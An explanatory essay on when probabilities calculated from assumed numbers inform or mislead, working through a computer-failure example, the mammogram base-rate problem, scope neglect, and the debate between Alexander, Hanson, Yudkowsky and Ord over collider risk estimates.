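# Probability estimates calculated from assumed numbers: when they inform and when they mislead

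## What a probability calculated from assumed numbers claims

People often estimate the probability of something they cannot measure by choosing numbers for the things it depends on and calculating the result. Climate scientists, epidemiologists, demographers and budget offices all do this, as does anyone who makes a rough calculation of whether a plan is likely to succeed. An *assumed input* is a number used in such a calculation that nobody has measured. It may be somebody's best guess or a value picked only for the sake of argument. Some writers hold that the result is better than an unaided gut feeling even when the inputs are made up, while others hold that the arithmetic makes guesses look more reliable than they are. They disagree partly about what a person who reports such a number is claiming.

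### The computer that might break

*If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (Alexander, 2013) recounts an exchange at a tutorial run by CFAR, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills. Scott Alexander, a blogger, attended the tutorial and describes his account as a heavily edited memory. The instructor, Julia, wanted to explain Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. She began by supposing that a student's computer had a 5% chance of breaking down each month. The student objected that this was not the real chance. Julia asked for a better figure, but the student refused to give one because any number would be made up. Julia agreed that in a sense it would be, but said that a made-up number still communicates something, since a 1% chance is very different from a 99% chance.

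Alexander's story makes the student look foolish, but the student's objection is relevant if the 5% is a claim about the real machine. It doesn't apply to a number chosen for practice, which is how Julia first used the 5%. Her sentence began with "suppose", and 7% would have served as well, so the machine's real failure rate didn't matter. She then asked what the student thought the chance was, which was a question about the real machine. Alexander defends the 5% as if it had been an answer to that question, writing that it reflects the knowledge that computers seldom break in any given month.

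Carrying the 5% through a year makes the difference easier to see. If the chance of a breakdown is 5% each month, the chance of getting through one month is 95%. If the months are also independent, meaning that what happens in one has no bearing on the next, the chance of getting through all twelve is 0.95 multiplied by itself twelve times, or 54%. The chance of at least one breakdown in the year is what remains:

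1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

The same sum gives 11% a year for a monthly chance of 1%, and 93% for a monthly chance of 20%.

Julia might write 46% on the board to show how a small monthly risk builds up. She is then using the number as an *illustration* of how a result depends on its inputs, without claiming that the inputs are right. The 11% and the 93% are part of the same illustration because they show how much the result changes with the inputs. The illustration could be wrong only if the arithmetic were wrong, though it could still be a poor example.

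Or she might assert that *if* the monthly chance is 5% and the months are independent, the probability of a breakdown within the year is 46%. This is a *conditional estimate*. She can also assert the 11% and the 93% without contradicting herself, because each figure rests on its own assumption. If the real monthly chance turns out to be 20%, all three statements are still true.

The estimate is close to pure mathematics if the condition includes independence, but otherwise it could be wrong even if the 5% is right. Someone who says only "if it is 5% a month, it is 46% a year" has also assumed that failures in different months are independent. That is a *structural assumption*, one about the form of the calculation rather than the value of an input. At the same monthly rate of 5%, the yearly figure would be 5% if the same one machine in twenty broke every month and the others never did, and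 60% if no machine broke more than once in the year. The assumption could be tested by using records from a large batch of machines that fail at 5% a month to count how many fail at least once in a year.

Finally, she might tell the student, without any "if", that the computer has a 46% chance of breaking this year. She has then made a *forecast*, a claim about how likely the event is, all things considered. The real failure rate, whether the months are independent, and anything else she knows about the machine bear on it. She can accept 11%, 46% and 93% as conditional estimates, but at most one of them can be her forecast. If she learns that machines of this kind fail at 20% a month, she should withdraw her 46% forecast.

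### Degrees of belief and how to score them

The student's protest that 5% was not *the* chance takes for granted that there is such a thing. David Spiegelhalter, a statistician at Cambridge, denies this for nearly all everyday cases in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (2024). One can go out and measure tomorrow's temperature and compare it with the forecast, but no instrument measures the probability of rain. Either it rains or it doesn't. He asks the reader to imagine that he has flipped a coin, peeked at it and covered it up. What is your probability that it is heads? Most people hesitate and then say 50–50 again, although nothing random remains and the only uncertainty is their own ignorance. (With live audiences he sometimes uses a two-headed coin, to show that even their first 50–50 rested on trusting him.)

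On this view, a probability is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly someone expects an event given what they know and assume. The mathematician Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 that the ordinary laws of probability follow from a person's preferences among gambles, so these beliefs must still obey rules. Almost every stated probability is made up in a sense, so the objection "I'd be making the number up" does not by itself count against this one. But some numbers are still unreasonable. Spiegelhalter remarks that if he claimed to be 99.9% certain that he could fly off his roof, he would be a poor assessor of probabilities.

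The view still allows for facts about failure rates. If a manufacturer has sold ten thousand of these computers, we can count the share that breaks each month, and a guess of 5% can be far off, but there is no such count for the probability that the student's own computer will break.

A single year can't refute a forecast that a computer has a 46% chance of breaking, whether or not it breaks, so the test needs many forecasts. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 46% scores 0.29 if the computer breaks and 0.21 if it doesn't, while a person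 who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. When an estimate can be compared with a true value, such as the manufacturer's failure rate, a simpler measure is the *error ratio*, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. A perfect estimate has an error ratio of 1, and a guess of 5% when the truth is 20% has an error ratio of 4.

### From conditional estimates to a forecast

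The notation P(X | a) stands for the probability of X on the supposition that a is true. Let X be a breakdown within the year and let a be a possible monthly failure rate. The three yearly figures are then three values of P(X | a). To get from these to P(X), the forecast, one has to say how likely each supposition is, multiply and add:

P(X) = sum over all a of P(X | a) × P(a)

For simplicity, suppose only three monthly rates are possible, and an optimist and a pessimist about computers assign different probabilities to them.

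| Monthly rate (a) | Breakdown within a year, P(X given a) | Optimist's P(a) | Pessimist's P(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 46% | 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 93% | 10% | 50% |
| **Forecast, P(X)** | | **33%** | **66%** |

The two agree on every conditional estimate and disagree only about P(a), which the twelve-month calculation doesn't include, yet one forecast is twice the other. A forecast requires P(a), so a person who reports 46% without it has given only a conditional estimate. If they present the 46% as a forecast, they have assigned all the probability to 5%, perhaps without noticing.

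Putting a best guess into the formula does not solve the problem. The optimist's average monthly rate is 4.5%, which the formula converts to 42% a year, well above the 33% that the optimist's beliefs imply.

A student who has consistent degrees of belief about the computer, and thinks the order of good and bad months makes no difference, already has such weights, even if they aren't written down. This follows from a theorem that the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti published in 1931. If order makes no difference, a breakdown in March followed by a quiet April is exactly as likely as the reverse. De Finetti proved, as Spiegelhalter retells it, that believing this is mathematically equivalent to treating the months as independent, with some fixed but unknown chance of a breakdown, and holding a spread of belief over what that chance is. The spread is P(a). A student who says there are no weights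 to report would therefore have to deny having degrees of belief on the question at all, as some opponents of invented numbers do.

Failure rates are not the only thing a calculation takes for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same formula to the soundness of the whole argument. They imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. What the report supplies is P(X | A), where A means that its argument is sound. The reader wants P(X), and for that needs two more numbers:

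P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. That figure could be exactly right if the argument is sound and still be useless as a forecast.

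The correction changes the computer estimate much less. If the twelve-month model has a 10% chance of being wrong in some way, and we guess a yearly risk of 30% in that case, the 46% drops only to 44%. Ord and colleagues also note that the correction matters when the calculated probability is extreme, but hardly at all when it is moderate. They add that no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is itself flawed, because that would take a further argument, which might have its own flaws. A forecaster who gives an "all things considered" probability is therefore responsible for allowing for such flaws, but can never completely do so.

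### Projections and predictions

Scientists who model the future have long used different names for the two claims. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, defines a projection in the glossary to its 2022 assessment as a potential future evolution of some quantity, often computed with a model, and adds that projections, unlike predictions, are conditional on assumptions "that may or may not be realised". *Why the term prediction is overused* (Verstegen and Scheider, 2023) defines a prediction as a probabilistic claim about what will happen and a projection as an if-then statement. It distinguishes them by how the modeller treats outside conditions. A weather model yields predictions because forecasters can say with confidence what those conditions will be over the next few days. A model of how pedestrians spread through a city yields projections because the modeller varies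 the mix of route-choosing habits to see what each mix would do.

Epidemiologists distinguish forecasts from scenario projections in nearly the terms of the formula above. According to *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, forecasts are unconditional, while scenario projections give the probability of outcomes if certain conditions hold and do not usually quantify the probability of those conditions, P(a).

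One good reason to leave out the probability of a condition is that the reader may be the one who chooses the condition. The climate scientist Mike MacCracken explained in the newsletter WeatherZine in 2001 that, for a decision maker, a prediction concerns something likely to occur whatever they do, whereas a projection concerns a possibility that their actions could normally influence. A government deciding on emissions wants to know what follows from each policy and has little use for a modeller's guess about which one it will pick. US federal budget projections work similarly. The Congressional Budget Office, in its 2026 outlook, projects federal debt at 120% of GDP in 2036 if the laws on taxes and spending generally stay as they are. The White House, in the *Current Services Estimates* chapter of its 2027 budget, says that such a baseline is a benchmark and not a prediction of how the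 budget process will end. One document can contain both kinds of claim, though, since the Congressional Budget Office bases its projections on its economic forecast.

That reason does not apply to the computer, because the student does not choose the failure rate. Nor does a demographer's reader choose the birth rate, and some demographers reject the distinction between projection and prediction. Ahlburg and Lutz (1999), in *The need to rethink approaches to population forecasts*, call it false. They note that a population projection is correct by definition unless someone has made an arithmetical or similar error, and that users need forecasts and treat projections as such. A demographer could publish any number of projections but publishes only a few, presumably the ones that seemed most likely. In *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting* (1984), the demographer Nathan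 Keyfitz had described with some irony how responsibility is divided, with the statistical agency responsible only for working out its assumptions and the user responsible for treating the result as a forecast. Publishing a medium estimate this way encourages people to believe it, while letting its author later deny having made a prediction.

The objection is strong against a single central figure but weaker against a range of scenarios, because choosing them may not imply that any of them is more likely than another. The IPCC's own data centre concedes the main point in its *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, which says that a projection becomes a forecast or prediction when someone brands it "most likely". The labels settle little in practice, since about 29% of respondents in a survey of climate scientists, *“Prediction” or “Projection”?*, associated projections with probable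 developments, contrary to the official usage.

A projection is also harder to check when P(a) is missing. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, a study of a project that pooled many teams' pandemic models, separates two reasons why a projection can miss. The assumptions may have failed, for instance because more people got vaccinated than the scenario specified, or the model may have been wrong even on its own assumptions. If a scenario was far from what happened, a good model should have produced numbers different from those observed, so a projection that matched them may have done so only because two errors cancelled.

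### What the disagreement turns on

Hardly anyone objects to a calculation offered only as an illustration, or to a conditional estimate that clearly states its assumptions. When someone uses the result as a forecast, the two camps disagree on several questions, which have different kinds of answers.

The calculation should be compared with a *direct estimate*, a number or judgement that someone gives at once from an overall impression. Almost any sane number beats no information, but Alexander himself grants that his serious opponents are defending ordinary judgement. Brier scores and error ratios can show whether the calculation or the direct estimate comes closer to the truth. The effect of a bad input also varies between calculations. Guessing 5% when the truth was 20% put the monthly figure out by a factor of four and the yearly one by a factor of two, but in other calculations a wrong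 input does more damage. An error in the structure may not show up however carefully one varies the inputs.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some members of the public, press and politicians mistook scenarios for forecasts (Ogden, Acheson and colleagues, 2024, *Mathematical modelling for pandemic preparedness in Canada*). If readers commonly overlook the assumptions behind an estimate, a careful author can mislead them without writing a false sentence. It is then an open question how much the author is to blame and whether stating the assumptions better would have prevented the misunderstanding.

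## The case for calculating with invented numbers

Scott Alexander wrote his 2013 essay to defend a stranger number than the 5% for the computer, an estimate that life in North Korea is 37% as good as life in the developed world. The estimate came from a scale he had worked on the week before, which rated how good life is in different circumstances. Alexander does not think 37% is objectively correct, but he finds it interesting because it conveys that life there is probably neither 90% as good as in the developed world nor two hundred times worse than death.

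The economist Robin Hanson had argued for the same habit in 2008, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, defends a more guarded version of it. Some of their arguments support writing down a number for what one believes, while others support the further step of calculating with such numbers, which needs its own defence.

### What a rough number rules out

Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) argues for stating probabilities as numbers rather than words. Suppose the leader of a team of experts reports that people are "very unlikely" to land on Mars by 2050. The same words would describe a landing on Pluto by then, which might be just possible if everything went right, and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics. A space agency might also act differently if the chance of a Mars landing is 5% than if it is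 25%, and "unlikely" covers both.

An estimate can be quite wrong and still be good enough to settle a decision. In *Bayesian Mindset*, Karnofsky works through a choice he faced in February 2021, when two friends invited him to meet indoors. He put the chance of catching COVID-19 at the visit at 1 in 2,000. He then guessed what he would lose if infected: a 1 in 500 chance of losing 50 years of life, a 10% chance of something as bad as losing one year, and a 50% chance of losing two weeks. The expected losses are 36.5, 36.5 and 7 days, or 80 days in all. Multiplying 80 days by the 1 in 2,000 chance of infection gives about an hour, so he should go if he would give up an hour of his life for the visit.

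If that result is off by a factor of three in either direction, the visit costs between twenty minutes and three hours. Either figure is enough to reject both the extreme caution and the extreme carelessness that Karnofsky saw in most people he knew. (The sum leaves out anyone he might go on to infect, and no better guess at the listed numbers would repair that.)

Philip Morse and George Kimball, pioneers of military operations research, recommended something similar in 1951. They said that the first study of any operation should look for possible improvements by a factor of 3 or 10, and that one significant figure is enough to find them. The blog post *Hemibel Thinking* (2004) quotes this passage as a warning against claims to precision, and the warning applies here too. Another of Karnofsky's examples is travel insurance that costs $10 and would pay $500. He thinks there is a 1% chance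 he would use it, which makes it worth $5, so he should not buy it. But he would break even at 2%, and few people could confidently say that their chance of cancelling a trip is 1% and not 2%.

The argument so far shows only that a rough number is better than nothing. Alexander compares the guess of 5% for the computer with a random number between 0 and 100. If the true monthly rate is 20%, the guess is off by 15 percentage points, while the random number would be off by 34 points on average. He then uses a problem from medicine to argue that a calculation can also beat a direct estimate.

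### A mammogram with a guessed prevalence

In a standard exercise, 1% of the women who attend a screening have breast cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of those who don't. The task is to find the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of them test positive. Of the other 9,900, about 950 test positive. So 80 of the roughly 1,030 women who test positive have cancer, or 7.8%. According to Alexander, most doctors say about 80%, which is about ten times the correct answer.

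Now suppose a doctor remembers how good the test is but has forgotten how common the disease is. If she makes up a prevalence p, the calculation becomes:

P(cancer | positive) = 0.80p / (0.80p + 0.096(1 − p))

| Guessed prevalence | Calculated chance of cancer | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 9.4 |
| 1% (correct) | 7.8% | 1 |
| 5% | 30% | 3.9 |
| 10% | 48% | 6.2 |
| 32% | 80% | 10.3 |

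The calculation gives a higher answer than intuition only if her guess is above about 32%. Her guess can also be too low, but by the error ratio the calculation does worse than intuition only if the guess is below about 0.09%. Alexander asks for a guess that is off by less than a factor of ten, and any such guess falls within these limits. A doctor who knows only that most women do not have breast cancer at any given time might well make such a guess.

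The example works well partly because the doctor knows the other two inputs. If she also had to guess how often healthy women test positive, she might say 1%, which sounds reasonable for a medical test. The calculation would then give 81% with a prevalence of 5%, which is no better than the gut feeling.

A guessed prevalence also does well here because the doctors' intuitive answer is so bad. If they had said 15%, they would have been wrong by only a factor of two, and a guessed prevalence would have to lie between 0.5% and 2.1% to do better. Alexander points out that one can make the doctors as wrong as one likes by changing the numbers in the problem. Other numbers would make them nearly right, so the exercise can't tell us how often intuition fails this badly in practice.

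### What doctors guess

In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 American primary care practitioners, about half of them still in training, to estimate the probability of disease before and after a test. One question described a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms and no particular risk factors. The median practitioner put her chance of breast cancer at 5% before a mammogram and 50% after a positive one. Estimates based on medical evidence were 0.2–0.3% before and 3–9% after.

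The practitioners' intuition about positive results was therefore as poor as Alexander supposed, but their guess at the prevalence was about 17 to 25 times too high, well outside his limit. The evidence that Morgan and colleagues collected implies that a positive mammogram multiplies the odds of cancer by 13 to 33. If the practitioners had calculated from their guess of 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, they would have got odds between 13 to 19 and 33 to 19, or a probability of 41% to 63%. Their direct answer of 50% falls inside that range.

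The survey covered three other conditions, and the same calculation gives mixed results for them.

| Condition | Median guess before the test | Calculated from that guess | Median direct answer after a positive test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5% | 41–63% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 10% | 18–23% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% | 69% | 80% | 0–8.3% |
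| Pneumonia | 80% | 91% | 95% | 46–65% |

Calculation would have helped a lot with ischaemia but only a little with the two infections. These figures are medians for the whole group, so an individual doctor could have done better or worse. Attending physicians, who have finished their training, guessed 2% for breast cancer, which is within a factor of ten of the evidence. Calculating from 2% gives 21–40%, which is closer to the truth than their direct answer of 50% but still far too high.

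The large gain for ischaemia comes from knowing the strength of the test. A positive exercise stress test multiplies the odds of ischaemia by only 2 to 2.7, but the practitioners answered as if it multiplied them by about 21. A doctor who put 21 into the formula would get 70% again, so the calculation corrects the intuitive answer only if the doctor looks up the figure for the test.

The practitioners still went wrong when the survey supplied all the numbers. For a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test that catches every case and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, their median estimate of the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease was 95%. The right answer is 2%. Even someone who misremembered the prevalence as 1 in 100 would calculate 17%. The problem extends beyond American practitioners. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of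 the test results*, a survey of 414 family doctors in Istanbul, found overestimates in all six of its scenarios. These results support Alexander's claim that people are very bad at combining such numbers in their heads. His further claim, that their guesses at the inputs will be good enough, holds for some of these diagnoses and fails for others.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Alexander's other main evidence against intuition is *scope neglect*, the tendency to respond similarly to a small problem and a far larger one of the same kind. He cites an experiment in which people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000.

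William Desvousges and colleagues did that study for Exxon after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Everyone involved expected a dispute over contingent valuation, which the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes as a survey method for estimating the value people place on things simply because they exist. The team surveyed three separate samples of people, asking the first what they would pay to prevent the accidental deaths of 2,000 migratory waterfowl, the second about 20,000 and the third about 200,000. All three groups gave essentially the same answer. Desvousges later wrote that this surprised him, because he had expected the method to pass such a simple test.

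One reason to be careful with the result is that Exxon had an interest in discrediting the method, although one of the researchers has said that the company did not influence the choice of topics or how the research was done. The same researcher later pointed out another reason, which is that each person saw only one number of birds. Someone who reads "20,000 birds" on its own has little idea whether that is a lot, while a shopper can usually compare a large packet with a small one. In at least one later comparison, people responded more to scale when they could choose between different amounts. Economists still find it hard to establish whether the values people state in such surveys respond to scale.

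Alexander counts the result as an error by a factor of a hundred. But that treats saving 200,000 birds as worth a hundred times as much as saving 2,000, a structural assumption that is not obviously right. A person who cares mainly that the species survives may reasonably give the same answer for both numbers if neither loss would threaten it.

The people in the study answered in dollars, but stating a number did not make them attend to scale. To account for it, they would have had to put a value on one bird and multiply by the number of birds. Scope neglect is therefore an argument for calculating, but not for attaching numbers to overall impressions. Karnofsky, who thinks his approach may be particularly useful against scope neglect, gives the more modest example of helping 10,000 people or 12,000, a difference that hardly anyone can feel but that is easy to include in a calculation.

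Alexander also expects numbers to help with political bias. He says we have all seen people approve of wars under a Republican president and condemn them under a Democratic one, even when the same war continues from one to the other. They would find this harder if they first had to put a number on the suffering that war causes. Karnofsky makes a related point about a House of Representatives debate on a spending bill. A Democrat spoke of Americans in need and a Republican of the wages of future generations, and a listener could not tell whether they disagreed about what the bill would do or about whom to help. The listener could tell if each gave probabilities for the bill's effects and said separately how much each effect matters. A politician who disguised a difference in values as a difference in predictions would have to give insincere probabilities and would, over time, build up a bad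 forecasting record.

This is plausible, but neither writer offers evidence that people who write numbers down are less partisan. Alexander's remedy also requires people to choose the number before they know what question it will be used to answer. Somebody who chooses the inputs afterwards can get almost any result. A participant in the online debate *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade offs* complains of seeing several "quantified" analyses that were only "vibes" with a number assigned.

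### A second opinion

Alexander also argues that a calculation can be useful even if it is no more accurate than intuition. He would apply made-up models to almost any problem, because a calculation has no common sense but also lacks the biases of a person's feelings, or at least has different ones. He regrets, for example, that nobody has extended the QALY, a unit that health economists use to combine length and quality of life, to questions outside health care. He expects such an extension to fail, but in a different way from our ordinary opinions, and thinks we might learn something from the difference.

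The statistics of averaging support him up to a point. Suppose a person's gut feeling is typically wrong by 1 unit and their calculation by 2, and that neither tends to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, and the person takes a weighted average with weight w on the calculation, the average squared error is:

(1 − w)² + 4w²

The typical error is smallest, at 0.89, when w is one fifth, so giving the worse method some weight is more accurate than using the better one alone. With equal weights the typical error is 1.12, so a person who split the difference would have done better to ignore the calculation.

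The improvement depends on the gut feeling and the calculation having different errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average squared error becomes 1 + 3w², and the best weight for the calculation is zero. The errors may often be correlated, since the same person supplies both the gut feeling and the inputs. The practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' study overestimated the probability of disease both before and after the test, so a calculation from their own guesses would have repeated much of the mistake. The calculation is worth more as a second opinion when at least some of its inputs come from another source.

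Instead of taking an average, Alexander would let people decide by feeling if they wish, as long as they have seen the calculation and know, for example, that one option kills two thousand people and the other causes twenty people about as much pain as a stubbed toe. If someone calculates 8% but their gut feeling is 80%, they learn that at least one of the estimates is badly wrong and can look for the mistake.

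### Numbers that someone can correct

Hanson was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *When Not To Use Probabilities* (2008), which advises against making up probabilities without a decent basis and holds that "Numbers should come from numbers." Hanson objected that most reasoning about social matters does not start from numbers, so the rule would stop him from giving numbers to most of what he thinks about. He advised picking a number out of the air and revising it at the slightest sign that it doesn't fit with one's other numbers. He thought the main danger was anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one thinks of.

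Assumed numbers can contradict each other. Suppose someone thinks that a bill will probably not pass, that the governing party will probably support it, and that it will probably pass if the party does. This sounds consistent. But if she gives the bill a 30% chance, the party's support 70%, and passage with that support 60%, she contradicts herself, because the last two numbers imply at least a 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% chance of passage. Hanson calls putting numbers on beliefs a powerful discipline for finding errors in one's reasoning. Yudkowsky agrees that it can expose an inconsistency but adds that it may not show how to remedy it. Here, she can't tell from the arithmetic whether to raise the 30% or lower one of the other numbers.

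Other people can also correct a stated number. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suspects that some writers avoid numbers because they prefer "the cloak of vagueness", and says he would love to be pinned down so that others can see whether his estimates need improving. Karnofsky describes a way to choose a number, using a ticket that pays $100 if fully self-driving cars are on sale by 2030. He would not pay $80 for it or sell it for $20, so his probability lies between 20% and 80%, and 50% is a reasonable start. Research can then narrow the range, and in 2030 anyone can score the estimate.

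This argument works well for forecasts with a date. It is weaker for the 37% for North Korea, which no event will confirm or refute, although a critic can still argue with the reasons for it. It also supports direct estimates as much as calculated ones. Alexander's later essay cites studies in which frequent users of probabilities were well calibrated, and in which the best forecasters' 23% was more accurate than the same forecast rounded to 20%. Those results show that a number can be informative even when no formula produced it, but not that the forecasters would have done worse without calculating. Karnofsky himself says that his approach has "a thin track record, so far" and that many of the calculations he has made are not worth using.

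### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Alexander grants that intuition is safer in one kind of case. He says a person who trusts calculation can easily end up giving everything they own to a crazy cult, a mistake gut feeling is good at avoiding. Philosophers call the problem *Pascal's mugging*. Suppose the cult promises to save a trillion lives in return for your savings. You think this is absurd and give it a chance of one in a billion. Multiplying the two gives an expected 1,000 lives saved, which is probably more than your savings could achieve anywhere else. If the right probability were one in a hundred billion billion, the expected number would be a hundred-millionth of a life. Both probabilities feel like "no", and most people have no way to choose between them.

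In the mammogram problem, a bad guess could cause only a limited error, because the answer had to lie between 0% and 100%. An expected number of lives has no upper limit, so if you lower your probability by a factor of a thousand, the cult can offset that by promising a thousand times as many lives.

The "modesty probabilities" that Karnofsky describes make this worse. People who have learned not to be overconfident often give a 1% or 10% chance to something they feel is almost impossible, because they don't know how to justify a lower number. One reader of Alexander's essay suggested being wary of any surprising conclusion that depends on a probability below one in ten thousand. That rule applies to someone who gives the cult one chance in a billion, but not to someone who gives it 1% out of modesty.

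## The case against putting numbers on guesses

Eliezer Yudkowsky's advice against made-up probabilities provoked Hanson's defence of them. In *When Not To Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky holds that the laws of probability govern all reasoning under uncertainty, even when nobody mentions a number. But he objects when people turn a feeling into a number, apply those laws to it, and adopt the result as their belief or decision. He thinks they would usually do better to leave the feeling as it is.

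### Catching a ball

Yudkowsky gives the example of catching a flying ball. A fielder could in principle list the places where it might land, assign each a probability and revise them at every glance, but he would probably drop the ball. His brain already handles the uncertainty without words, and the verbal part of it may be worse at the job. Yudkowsky thinks people can likewise do worse when they translate a vague doubt into "one in a thousand". People's brains are not that well calibrated, so we shouldn't expect events they give those odds to happen one time in a thousand.

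He also gives less weight than Hanson does to the contradictions that numbers expose. If two maps of a town disagree, at least one is wrong, but somebody could redraw one to match the other without leaving the house, and then both might be wrong. He admits to a contradiction of his own. A lottery machine with a one in a million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that was about to start up near Geneva. That suggests he puts the collider's risk below one in a million. Yet he doesn't believe he could make a million statements as well supported as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He leaves the contradiction alone until he can see which change would make him more accurate. (One reader suggested a source for it: the lottery alarms us partly because somebody must have built a machine that can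 destroy the world, and machines sometimes go off by accident.)

Yudkowsky concedes that almost any numerical basis is likely to beat a vague feeling, since humans are terrible statisticians. He objects to numbers that don't come from a numerical procedure. A doctor who half remembers how common breast cancer is has some basis for her guess, so his objection need not apply to her calculation.

The comparison with catching a ball is also limited, because a fielder has tried to catch thousands of balls and seen each time whether his hand was in the right place. In a later discussion of the essay, one reader said he gets similar feedback from invented numbers. If he tells himself there is a 70% chance that Bob will be late, and Bob turns up early, he notices that he may have misjudged Bob. With only a vague expectation, he would have missed this. Nobody has had either kind of feedback on experiments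 that might destroy the Earth, so there is little reason to trust a feeling about them that hasn't been turned into a number.

### One in a thousand times one in a thousand

Some people feared that the collider could produce a black hole, or an exotic form of matter, that would consume the planet. In July 2008, at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky heard a speaker argue that the papers showing the machine to be safe might be wrong. The speaker estimated at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the papers' theory, model or calculations contained a mistake and, if they did, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world. Multiplying these gives at least a one in a million chance of destruction, or at least 6,500 expected deaths among the 6.5 billion people then alive.

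Yudkowsky does not name the speaker, but it was almost certainly Toby Ord. On 20 July, three days before Yudkowsky's essay appeared, Ord presented *Probing the Improbable*, a paper he co-wrote that sorts mistakes into those same three kinds.

In the paper's formula, given earlier, a physicist's calculation supplies only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is sound. A forecast also requires P(not A), the chance that the argument is flawed, and P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if it is. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano of CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at the same conference. If P(X | A) is that small, nearly all of the risk comes from a possible flaw, so the forecast depends on P(not A) and P(X | not A), which no physicist had calculated.

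Yudkowsky says these numbers came out of thin air, but one of them, the chance of a flaw, has a numerical basis of the sort he accepts. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They add that hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, and that roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample from two leading journals contained errors. None of this evidence concerns collider safety. They have nothing comparable for the chance of disaster given a flaw, and they say that few people would dispute how little we know about it.

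In an earlier case, an influential safety analysis of a collider at Brookhaven, New York, put the risk from exotic matter below 2 in a billion per year. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It relied on the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had not survived. Their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, below 1 in a trillion per year, so the conclusion apparently held despite the flaw. One case can't show how often that happens, but the chance that an argument is flawed may be much larger than the chance of a disaster.

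The paper is more careful with its numbers than the talk Yudkowsky describes. It multiplies 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 1,000 only for an imaginary report. For the real collider, it works backwards from the number of expected deaths that society would accept. If that limit is 1,000, P(X | not A) × P(not A) must be no more than about 1.5 in 10 million. If only 1 in 10,000 such safety arguments is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues think it overly bold to assume this without a substantial argument.

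A reader can use that break-even value of 0.15% without believing any of the invented inputs. But the inputs themselves settle little, because a tenfold change in one of them can reverse the decision, and nobody knows them to within a factor of ten. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if there is one, the expected deaths are 650, which is within the limit. Raising the chance of a flaw to 1 in 1,000 returns the figure to 6,500, which is well over it. Ord and colleagues call their figures purely illustrative, but they go beyond illustration when they say that they can find no plausible combination that meets the limit without a good deal of further argument.

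Ord had made the same case in April without inventing any numbers. In *These are not the probabilities you are looking for* (2008), he wrote that the real chance of disaster was impossible to calculate precisely but much higher than the official odds, and he told a commenter that he wanted honesty from CERN rather than a precise figure. His argument is enough to stop a reader from relying on the official odds, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to switch the machine on. The official figure for one of the dangers was 1 in 50 million, and a chance "much higher" than that could still be very low. His co-author Anders Sandberg made a similar complaint in *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008), writing that Ord's point was important but that it was not clear what the right kind of estimate would be.

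### Yudkowsky's three objections

Yudkowsky would have accepted the reasoning if the speaker had said only that the papers might be wrong and that nobody knows what would happen then. One of his objections to the numbers is that they make shaky reasoning seem authoritative. The press coverage supports this objection. Bailey (2008), in Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, reported Ord's talk under a headline that presented the chance of a flawed argument as the chance that the world would end. Ord wrote in to correct it, giving his overall estimate as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Sixteen months later the economist Kevin Hassett (2010), in *Atom Smasher Exposes Hole in Earth's Defenses*, reported the range as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million and added that if these numbers were correct, which they might not be, the collider was "the biggest policy error of all time". Both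 mistakes made the danger look greater. But Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ also seems authoritative, and it leaves out the chance of a mistake.

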